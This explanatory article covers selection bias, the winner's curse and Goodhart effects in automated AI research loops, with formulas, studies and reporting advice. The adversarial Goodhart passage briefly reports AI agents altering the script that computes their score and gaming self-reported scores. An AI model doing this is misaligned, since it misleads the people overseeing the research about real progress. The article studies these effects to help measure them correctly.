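# Selection bias and Goodhart effects in automated research loops that keep what scores best

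## What happens when a research loop keeps whatever scores best?

An automated research loop is a program that repeatedly proposes a change to a system, scores the changed version, and keeps the change if the score went up. The system might be a machine-learning model, the prompt that steers a chatbot, or ordinary software. Each version the loop scores is a *candidate*. Engineers have used simple loops of this kind for well over a decade to tune the settings of machine-learning models. In newer loops, an AI agent (a language model that can run code and work through many steps unaided) generates the changes, writes the code for them, and reads the results before trying again.

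When a research loop keeps whatever scores best, the winning score tends to be too high. Part of the excess is luck. Among many candidates, some score above their real level by chance, and those are more likely to win. This is the *winner's curse*. The rest arises because a candidate can score well through some quirk of the scoring. A loop that selects on the score tends to find such candidates, so the score tracks the real goal less and less closely, which is a *Goodhart effect*.

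The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions for offshore oil leases. In 1971, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield described how the company that most overestimated the oil under a tract tended to win the lease and overpay. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler coined "optimizer's curse" for the same disappointment without an auction, when one decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value.

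AI companies now have the capacity to run such loops in large numbers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, summarising Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That figure includes work that doesn't involve such loops, such as fixing bugs, so it indicates how much labour is available but not how many loops are running.

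### One loop, step by step

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran a simple loop on a public data set called Covertype. The task is to predict whether a patch of forest has one particular type of tree cover or one of six others. The loop starts with a working gradient-boosting model, which makes predictions by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each round then goes as follows.

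1. A small language model proposes up to eight modifications. Each may change at most two things among the type of model, the input features, the preprocessing and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as tree depth that someone has to fix before training.
2. The program trains each modified version on 50,000 examples.
3. It scores each one on an evaluation set, of 2,000 examples in some runs and 10,000 in others.
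4. In the plainest version of the loop, it promotes the candidate with the largest gain over the current system. If no candidate gained, it reverts to the current system.

*Promotion* is the decision to replace the current best system with a candidate. A *false promotion* replaces it with a candidate that is no better. Over 200 rounds, the loop scores up to 1,600 candidates on the same few thousand evaluation examples. A loop tests far fewer if each candidate takes hours to train.

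A well-run loop needs three sets of data besides the training data. The 2,000 or 10,000 examples in step 3 are the *search set*, on which the loop repeatedly scores candidates and uses the results to guide the search. A *selection set* that the search never used can then serve to pick the final system from a short list. A *sealed test set* influences neither search nor selection. The people running the loop score the final system on it once and report that score. The test set has to be separate from the selection set because luck also helps the winner when choosing among ten finalists. Sun and colleagues kept 50,000 further examples out of the loop to measure true improvement.

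Many of the original papers call the search set the "validation set", but the agent system in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses "val" for the selection set.

### Where a winning score comes from

A simple sum helps to keep the causes of a high score apart:

score = true quality + metric error + evaluation noise

The sum is a bookkeeping device, not an established formula. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the metric as the goal plus a random term. The sum starts from that model and splits the difference between metric and goal into two parts.

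*True quality* is how well the candidate does what the people running the loop want, expressed on the same scale as the score. *Evaluation noise* is the part of the score due to chance, such as which items are in the evaluation set or which random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) a run uses. It would not repeat in a fresh measurement. For a predictor that is right 80% of the time, the score on 2,000 items has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so a half-point gain on one such score is weak evidence of improvement. *Metric error* is the part of the score that repeats on fresh data but does not reflect the goal.

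Take a loop that improves the prompt of a customer-service chatbot. An automated grader reads the answers to 400 test questions, and the score is the percentage that it accepts. Unknown to the designers, the grader accepts long answers too readily. The loop tries three candidates, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | True quality | Metric error | Evaluation noise | Score | Average score on fresh questions |
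|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clearer instructions | 72 | 0 | −1 | 71 | 72 |
| B: reworded greeting | 70 | 0 | +3 | 73 | 70 |
| C: answers twice as long | 68 | +5 | +1 | 74 | 73 |

The loop keeps C, the worst of the three. It uses only the score column, and high true quality, metric error or evaluation noise can each put a candidate at the top of that column. Large values of metric error and evaluation noise are therefore more common among the highest scorers than in the pool as a whole. High true quality is also more common among them, which is why keeping the best score usually does some good.

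### Luck, reuse, and a metric that misses the goal

Luck alone can raise the best score when a loop tries many candidates. If someone trains the same model with a hundred different seeds and keeps the best run, its score will be above the average, but much or perhaps all of that gain would vanish on new data. This inflation depends on the number of candidates and how noisy each score is.

*Adaptive reuse* is a separate, less obvious problem: scoring new candidates on data whose earlier results shaped those candidates. Suppose that, by chance, the 2,000 forest patches in the search set include too many of the target type at one elevation. A candidate that relies on that elevation scores slightly higher, and the loop keeps it. The next proposals build on it, and some rely on that elevation more heavily. After enough rounds, the current system fits the quirks of those 2,000 patches without ever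 having trained on them. A candidate can then score too high even if it is the only one in its round, because its ancestors were all scored on the same data. Sun and colleagues write that the candidates become "functions of the evaluation set", which breaks the assumption in standard statistical tests that candidates are chosen independently of the data.

The third problem is a metric that misses the goal, as the grader in the chatbot example does when it favours length.

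Fresh data can remove the bias that luck and adaptive reuse add to the final score, but it can't repair a bad choice of system. If the operators score one finished system once on data that had no part in producing it, noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, whatever happened during the search. In the table, B falls back to 70 on average and A overtakes it. But if the loop has already discarded A because of the first scores, the operators will get an accurate score for a mediocre system.

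Supplying new data in every round also helps less than one might hope. It would end adaptive reuse, but Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several candidates, and testing over many rounds, would still produce false promotions. For example, if a loop runs one test per round, with a 5% chance of passing a useless change, then 200 rounds of useless changes yield about ten false promotions, even with new data every time. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Because this correction is well understood, luck is the easiest of the three problems to address.

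Fresh data does not help against metric error. On new questions, C in the table loses the one point it gained by luck but still leads with 73, because the same grader scores the new answers and still favors length. Fresh data also does not help when it comes from the same wrong population as the original test set. If the chatbot's 400 questions came from business customers but most of its users are private customers, 4,000 more questions from business customers will confirm the wrong ranking more precisely. Exposing the fault requires changing what the loop measures or evaluating the candidate some other way.

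### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take as their starting point in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this happens and note that several often occur together.

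*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. Selecting for a high value of the metric also selects for a large difference between the metric and the goal. For example, a research loop may keep a training recipe because one run drew a favourable seed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it apparently the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because the gap between score and quality will always be there, but someone who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can predict its size and discount a high score in advance. Selection still helps on average in this case, but by less than the scores suggest. When the gap comes from evaluation noise, regressional Goodhart and the winner's curse are the same thing.

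*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates outside the range where the measure tracked the goal. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. Skill and score can rise together up to 95%, but a candidate that scores higher must have reproduced some of the wrong answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime, and distinguish it from cases where the measure was only ever an approximation. Similarly, a loop may rank models after a short training run because early scores predict final scores among ordinary models. It may then promote a candidate that learns quickly at first and then stalls. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

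In *causal* Goodhart, the measure does correlate with the goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies optimization against a learned model of answer quality, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so the quality model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimizing against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Candidate C is an example of causal Goodhart.

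*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second actor with goals of its own. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. In a research loop, the second actor is the agent, which is told to raise the score and alters something the designer assumed was fixed, such as the script that computes the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its models too weak to manipulate a measure in this way and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues listed agents "gaming" their self-reported scores among the causes of the gap between search results and test results.

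The extremal, causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law all work through metric error, and fresh data from the same source does not remove any of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect on the goal depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and find that long tails favour Goodhart's law.

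The tail matters more as loops get bigger. Suppose one candidate in a thousand contains a leak, a flaw that lets it read the answers and score close to 100%. A search over ten candidates has about a 1% chance of including a leaking candidate. A search over 1,600, the most the forest loop could reach, has about an 80% chance. Hardly any sound candidate can outscore a leaking one, so once the loop finds one, it will probably keep it to the end.

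## How much is the winning score inflated, and can it be corrected?

If we ignore metric error for now, a score is true quality plus evaluation noise. In the simplest case, where all candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, we can calculate the size of the winner's curse in advance.

### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose a loop scores N candidates of identical quality, and the noise in each score is a separate draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average. The top score, however, equals the true quality plus the largest of N noise draws, and on average that excess is

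inflation = s × E(N)

E(N) is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all N draws fall below x is the chance that one draw does, raised to the power N. For 100 draws, this chance is one half at about x = 2.46, which is therefore the median of the largest draw. The average, E(100), is slightly higher at 2.51.

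For the earlier predictor, which is right 80% of the time on 2,000 items, s = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points.

| Candidates scored (N) | E(N) | Inflation in points, with s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.9 |

Someone who tries 100 pointless variations of an 80% system should expect the best of them to score about 82.2%. Anthropic has acknowledged an upward bias of this kind in a figure that was the best of about 150.

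Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.7 points of inflation, and a search set of about 3,300 items instead of 2,000 would cancel the increase. Inflation falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. The same square root appears in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026), which shows that the first quarter of the items produces half of the winner's surplus of correct answers. In the example, the best of 100 equal candidates gets about 45 more answers right on 2,000 items than its quality warrants, and about 22 of that surplus comes from the first 500 items. The surplus grows more slowly than the search set, so it shrinks as a percentage of the items.

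Many texts approximate E(N) as √(2 ln N), which is much too high for small N. For four candidates it gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). Correcting a score with this approximation therefore subtracts too much.

The bell curve is an assumption, and a poor one for very small search sets. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives an upper limit on the inflation without it. If the errors are independent and all have standard deviation s, the inflation for ten candidates cannot exceed 2.1 × s, whatever the shape of the noise, compared with 1.54 × s for normal noise. The gap widens with the number of candidates. For 50 candidates the limit is 4.9 × s and the normal value is 2.25 × s, so for large pools the limit is too loose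 to be very useful as an estimate.

### When some candidates really are better

The winning score is most inflated when all candidates are equally good, and searching such a pool gains nothing. Usually the candidates differ. Let t be the standard deviation of their true quality, and assume that true quality also follows a bell curve. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and the winner's score exceeds the pool average by E(N) × √(t² + s²).

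Part of that lead is real and part is luck, and on average they divide in the ratio t² to s². The reason is that a high total usually comes from both ingredients at once, and the ingredient that varies more contributes more. For 100 candidates and s = 0.9 points:

| Spread of true quality (t) | Winner's apparent lead over the pool average | Real part | Luck | True lead of the best candidate in the pool |
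|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

In the row where t equals s, the search score shows a lead of 3.2 points, half of which will disappear on new data. The other 1.6 points are a real improvement over picking a candidate at random. With the same t and s, the real improvement grows from about 1.0 point with 10 candidates to 1.6 with 100 and 2.0 with 1,000, provided that the later candidates are on average as good as the earlier ones. The search can be useful even when the reported lead is too large, which may be why people who run such loops often don't notice the problem.

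*Valuing Winners* (2026), an analysis of selection bias in randomised experiments, distinguishes two measures of the overstatement. The first is the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's own true value. The second is the gap between that estimate and the highest true value among the candidates. In the row with t = 0.9, the first gap is 1.6 points and the second is 0.9. The 0.7-point difference is the quality lost by not picking the best candidate, which statisticians call regret. Someone about to deploy the winner needs the first gap, so "inflation" here means that gap.

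In the table, inflation also falls as the real differences between candidates grow, because a candidate that is far ahead can win without luck. De la Pena and colleagues prove more generally that differences in true quality can only reduce the amount by which the top score exceeds the best candidate's true quality.

Selection inflates scores even when a loop tests only one candidate per round and keeps it only if it beats the current system. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise in the measured gain will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured gain exceeds the true one by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

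Hu and Tang also tested how well such formulas fit real loops. In each round, a small language model (Qwen2.5, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters) wrote four rewrites of its own task instructions, and the loop promoted the best one if it beat the current instructions. They then measured the true effect on 600 held-out items. Their prediction accounts for noise that the candidates share and for the rule that only positive gains are promoted, and it takes the mean and spread of true effects from a separate pilot run. They applied it to 72 promotions from the first round, before any earlier decision had used the search set.

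| Items in the search set | Average overstatement of the gain, observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The predicted inflation matches the observed inflation well on average but poorly in particular cases. With 16 items, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gains were inflated by 1.9 points on a question-classification task, against a predicted 5.9, and by 12.9 points on a set of banking queries, against a predicted 7.0. Each of those settings contributed only four to six promotions, so chance may explain much of the scatter. Hu and Tang interpret the result as agreement on average, not as calibration, which seems right. The formulas are useful for deciding how large a search set has to be, but much less useful for correcting a particular score.

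### Noise that all candidates share

So far each candidate has had its own separate luck. In most loops all candidates answer the same items, and if that set happens to contain many hard questions, every score drops together. Such shared noise makes the reported level wrong, but it raises no candidate above another and so plays no part in who wins. Only the private part of each candidate's noise inflates the winner. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, the private part has standard deviation s × √(1 − ρ), and

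inflation = s × √(1 − ρ) × E(N)

We can estimate ρ by counting the items on which exactly one of two systems is right. Suppose both systems have 80% accuracy and this happens on 8% of the items. If their mistakes were independent, it would happen on 32%. The ratio 8/32 equals 1 − ρ, so ρ is 0.75. With this ρ, the score of the best of 100 equally accurate candidates on 2,000 items is inflated by 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 points if their mistakes were independent. Six independent candidates would inflate the score by about as much as these 100 do.

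A simulation by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, offers a check. They simulated candidates that all had a true accuracy of 59.6%, scored them on the same 500 items of varying difficulty, and recorded how far the best score exceeded 59.6%. The difficulties they chose imply a ρ of about 0.23.

| Candidates | Formula with ρ = 0 | Formula with ρ = 0.23 | Simulated inflation |
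|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

All figures are in points. The formula that ignores the shared items gives an estimate that is too high in every case, while the corrected formula is off by at most about 0.3 points.

In the same simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave one system 50 candidates and its rival three, all equally good, and compared the best score from each. The system with 50 won 94% of the time, which is almost exactly 50/53, the chance that the luckiest of 53 equal candidates belongs to the larger group. When two teams compare their best scores, the winner can therefore simply be the team that searched more.

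Scoring all candidates on the same items reduces the inflation because shared noise cancels. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this with eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter language model, which differed in prompting style and in the randomness of their answers. When every configuration answered the same 64 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the best score exceeded the accuracy of the truly best configuration by 3.1 points. When each configuration got eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. Much of this difference comes from the number of answers per configuration, since eight questions give about 2.8 times as much noise as 64. Correlated errors account for most of the rest. Across all the settings they tested, sharing questions reduced the excess by a median factor of 4.9.

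Shared items also led to better choices on MMLU-Pro, where regret was 0.4 points, against 2.5 without them. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, regret was about 0.5 points with either design, so shared items improve the choice less reliably than they improve the reported score. Viakhirev and colleagues also found that some errors were negatively correlated in one of their nine pools of candidates, so an operator should check the correlation rather than assume it.

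AI-written candidates tend to resemble one another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured this for prompts on three text-classification tasks with two small language models. It varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the search set from 20 to 200 items. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts that a language model had written from scratch were the least diverse. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. If that holds for research agents, a loop that generates hundreds of near-duplicates inflates its winning score less than the raw count suggests, but it also explores less than it appears to.

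The preprint's figures are not entirely consistent, though. It reports a bias of 8.8 points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 items in one task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective. On 100 items, s is at most 5 points, so four independent, equally good candidates would inflate the winning score by only about 5 points. Reaching 8.8 would take at least 16. The preprint also describes correlated candidates as "inflating" the bias, but the formula implies that correlation reduces it, as does the preprint's own finding that a correction based on the full count overshoots. Its evidence that the raw count overstates the problem looks sounder than any particular effective count.

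### Noise from the random seed

Sampling of items isn't the only source of luck. When a loop compares training methods, the seed changes the trained model, and with it the score. The two kinds of noise add as variances:

s² = s(items)² + s(seed)²

Each candidate has its own seed, so testing all candidates on the same items does not cancel seed noise. If seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points in the example with ρ = 0.75, the private part of the noise rises from 0.45 to 0.83 points, and the inflation for the best of 100 equal candidates rises from 1.1 to 2.1 points. Training each candidate with five seeds and averaging the scores lowers the inflation to about 1.4 points but takes five times as much training compute. Adding test items would not reduce the seed noise.

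Whether a lucky seed counts as noise depends on what the loop keeps. If it keeps the trained model, the improvement from the seed is real, and fresh data will confirm it. If it keeps the training method, that improvement is lost when someone later trains a new model. Viakhirev and colleagues took the first view for a pool of handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds, treating each trained model as a fixed candidate with its own true accuracy. In a choice among eight of them on 64 shared items, the winner's score was 0.8 points above the true accuracy of the best model, and the winner's own true accuracy was 0.3 points below the best model's. Neither figure includes the effect of retraining, which matters for a loop that searches for methods.

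### Discounting the score

Hu and Tang cite a 1984 paper by Harrison and March on this kind of disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate should on average turn out worse than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The argument does not assume normally distributed errors. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the errors. The winner's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors could put the wrong option on top.

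Smith and Winkler's first example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, which is E(3). The inflation shrinks when the true values differ. The original paper put it at 0.22 when neighbouring options were one standard deviation apart, but that figure came from a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007), the published correction, raised it to 0.54, at a distance where the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the choice is right 92% of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average.

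Their remedy is to adjust the estimates before using them, by a Bayesian method that they describe as "disciplined skepticism". (They were not alone in proposing it: the author of the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) recalls co-writing a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis that appeared a year later and has since collected three citations.) Treat the candidates as members of a population, and pull each score towards the population average in proportion to how much of the spread is noise. With bell curves for both quality and noise, this gives

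best guess = pool average + t² / (t² + s²) × (score − pool average)

The operators don't know t, but they can estimate it. If 100 scores have a variance of 1.6 and the noise variance is 0.8, the variance of the true scores, t², is about 0.8, and the formula keeps half of each candidate's lead over the pool average. A winner that led by 3.2 points has an estimated true lead of 1.6. When the candidates are scored on the same items, s should be the standard deviation of only the noise private to each candidate, because the shared noise moves the pool average too.

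The formula needs no extra term to account for the candidate having won. Once we know the population and the candidate's own score, learning that all other scores were lower tells us nothing more about the candidate's quality. The correction therefore does not require counting N.

Bradley Efron, in a 2011 paper on Tweedie's formula and selection bias, discussed a version that drops the bell curve for true quality and keeps it only for the noise:

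best guess = score + s² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at that point)

Above the bulk of the scores the density falls, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the version above. It is useful because one can estimate the density from the scores themselves. But the winner sits at the edge of the pool, where there are few scores and the slope is hardest to estimate.

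Shrinkage can change which candidate wins, but only when some scores are noisier than others. Research loops often create this situation by screening some candidates on a small subset and others on the whole search set. Suppose t is 0.9, candidate A leads by 4 points on 200 items, and candidate B leads by 2.5 points on 2,000 items. The noise for A has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the formula keeps only a tenth of its lead, or 0.4 points. It keeps half of B's lead, or 1.25 points. A loop that compares raw scores would promote A. When candidates have had unequal amounts of testing, it is therefore worth applying shrinkage before choosing between them, not only in the final report.

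Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on real data, estimating the factor from the spread of scores within each round. With 16 items, the winners' measured advantage over their round was on average 5.0 points above the true one before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of it afterwards. The true advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the model and task, so the amount of shrinkage needed varied widely. Estimates of the factor from a single run were also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bell-curve version tended to keep too much of the lead when a few rewrites were extremely bad, because these made the true spread look larger than it was among the competitive rewrites.

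The most important assumption is that the winner comes from the same population as the other candidates. After a hundred tweaks that each moved the score by half a point, the formula will discount a real breakthrough as though it were a lucky tweak. It can also discount too little, because a candidate that reads leaked answers would raise the estimate of t and so reduce the discount on its own score.

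Subtracting the expected inflation, s × E(N), is a cruder alternative that overcorrects when the candidates are alike. In the prompt-selection preprint, a correction based on the full number of candidates overshot so much that it did worse than no correction. One based on the effective number of candidates matched or beat the other methods, including a bootstrap and cross-fitting (which selects on one part of the data and scores on another), on mean squared error.

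### Scoring the winner again

Scoring the winner again on items the search did not use requires none of these assumptions about the pool, because the noise in the new score did not influence which candidate won.

A score on fresh items is right only on average. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items, which removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. With 2,000 items and 80% accuracy, a fresh score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, no smaller than the original score's. Scoring the old system on the same fresh items makes the comparison more precise. If the two systems disagree on 8% of the items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 if each were scored on separate items.

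In the example with t = s, the discounted search score has a typical error of 0.6 points, against 0.9 for the fresh score, because it also uses information about the pool from the other 99 candidates. A weighted average of the two has an error of about 0.5. But the discounted score is this precise only if the model of the pool is right, and comparing it with the fresh score will show when the model is wrong. If the two differ by several points, it is sensible to believe the fresh one.

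Viakhirev and colleagues treat the top search score and an independent score of the winner as estimates of the best candidate's quality. On average, the search score is too high and the independent score is too low by the amount of the regret, so the two bracket that quality.

All this holds only if the fresh set is used once. If the operators reject a finalist because of its score on the fresh set and try another, the fresh set becomes part of the selection, and adaptive reuse begins.

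### Evaluating the whole search

With only 1,000 labelled items, a large sealed test set leaves too few for the search, and a small one gives a score too imprecise to be useful. Nested evaluation avoids this tradeoff by repeating the search. The operators divide the items into five parts, run the entire search on four of them, and score the winner on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the five scores. The operators can therefore use every item for testing without scoring any system on items from its own search.

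The average describes the search procedure rather than a particular system. The five searches will probably produce five different winners, and the system that the operators deploy comes from a sixth search on all 1,000 items. The average therefore estimates how good a system the loop delivers when given data like this, which is more useful for comparing two loops. The estimate is slightly low because each search had only 800 items to work with. It also relies on the searches being separate, and an AI agent that remembers what worked in an earlier search carries over information from the left-out part. Running all six searches takes six weeks of computing if one search takes a week.

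Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, which needs less compute because it runs the search only once. The search uses one set of items and ends with a frozen shortlist of candidates. SIREN then randomly splits a separate pool of items in half, using one half to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the weighted mixture. It averages the results over ten such splits and estimates the uncertainty by resampling. The guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, and a second run of the search might have produced a different one.

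They tested SIREN with 11 open language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Random search and the prompt-optimisation library DSPy each tuned every model's prompts automatically at four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens, giving 176 cases. For each case they compared SIREN with the naive report, which is the highest score that any shortlisted candidate got on the whole pool. They computed the reference value from 100,000 random splits of the same pool.

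| Questions and tuning method | Naive report minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Right verdict on tuned versus untuned, naive | Same, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 points | 0.0 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.1 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +0.1 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | −0.2 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

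Under random search, the naive report was wrong more often than right about whether tuning had helped at all.

But these gaps depend heavily on the reference, which uses SIREN's own weighting rule. Under that rule, a candidate's weight grows exponentially with its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so a candidate with 35% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 25%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a good winner exceeds that average partly because it is better. The table thus comes closer to showing the winner's apparent lead than the part of that lead due to luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps mix estimation error with differences between the reporting rules. In a further analysis, they judged each method by the fresh-data performance of its own rule. The naive report was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24,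 and both gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases.

In this experiment, the winner's curse itself seems to have been small, a fraction of a point, which is unsurprising with a few similar prompts and a separate evaluation pool. The simulation with equal candidates is better evidence that inflation can reach several points, and Hu and Tang's small search sets are better evidence that it does so in practice. The MMLU-Pro tables do show that a report has to specify whether it describes the single winner or a typical product of the search, because the two can differ by more than the gain from tuning.

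### Confidence intervals for a winner

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, is valid for a candidate chosen before seeing the scores. For the best of N equal candidates with independent noise, it contains the true score only when the largest noise draw is below 1.96 standard deviations. That happens 78% of the time with 10 candidates and 8% of the time with 100.

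The crudest correction is to widen the interval until it would hold for all candidates at once. For 100 candidates, this means 3.5 standard deviations on either side, or about 3.1 points in the running example. This works however the candidates' scores are correlated. But the interval is wider than necessary when one candidate is so far ahead that luck can hardly have decided the outcome, because its width depends on the number of candidates and not on how close their scores are.

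*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) computes a confidence interval for the winner's true score that depends on how close the runner-up was. Given that the winner beat the runner-up, its score cannot have been lower than the runner-up's, so its noise follows a bell curve with the lower part cut off. If the runner-up is far behind, the cut removes almost nothing and the interval is close to the usual one, but if the two scores are close, the cut removes a lot and the interval extends much lower. The method assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the operators know their variances and correlations. When the scores are very close, the interval can be too wide to be useful, and the paper also offers a hybrid method that limits this.

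*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces an alternative, the "zoom correction", which assumes no particular distribution, adapts to the strength of the selection bias, and allows any dependence between candidates. This makes it a better fit for a research loop, where nobody knows the correlations between hundreds of candidates that descend from one another. But all of these intervals assume that the candidates did not depend on the data that scored them. In a loop that builds each proposal on earlier scores, that holds only if the operators score the finished candidates on a separate selection set.

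### What a report of a winner should state

A reader who sees only "our loop reached 83.2%" cannot tell whether to subtract nothing or three points. The number of candidates is the easiest item to supply and the easiest to fudge, because it must include everything the loop scored, including abandoned branches and failed runs. The forest-cover loop described earlier scored up to 1,600 candidates, for which E(N) is about 3.4.

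To estimate the noise, a reader needs both the number of items and the share of items on which the top candidates disagree, which gives the correlation between their scores. Without that share, a reader who applies the formula for independent candidates may overcorrect by a factor of two. If the loop trains models, the report should also give the number of seeds per candidate and the spread between seeds, and specify whether the final score is for one trained model or for a method that others will retrain.

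A report should give the fresh score first, with its interval and the old system's score on the same items. Hu and Tang similarly ask that studies of self-improving systems report held-out gains with their uncertainty. An invented entry might read: "81.4% on 2,000 items never used before (95% interval 79.7 to 83.1), against 80.1% for the old prompt on the same items; search score 83.2%, the best of 100 prompts on 2,000 shared items, with about 8% disagreement between leading prompts." If the old and new prompts also disagree on about 8% of items, the gain of 1.3 points is about two standard errors above zero, so a real improvement is likely but a 3-point improvement is quite unlikely.

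## Did earlier automated searches and shared benchmarks overfit?

Long before AI agents began proposing candidates, researchers used programs to tune hyperparameters and design neural networks, and they scored thousands of models on the same public test sets. These searches did overfit, but the damage was mostly small and was worst where evaluation data were scarce.

### Hyperparameter search

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, began with an artificial problem for which they could compute a classifier's true error. They drew 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each. On each one, a program adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error, which is measured by holding out each part of the data in turn and scoring a classifier trained on the rest. The average cross-validation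 error fell throughout, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted quirks of each data set's 64 examples.

They then compared two versions of one classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. The simple version has one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible version has one for each. The flexible version can imitate the simple one by making all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On a heart-disease data set with 13 features and 170 training examples, the flexible version's selection score was 13% better, so the search chose it, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

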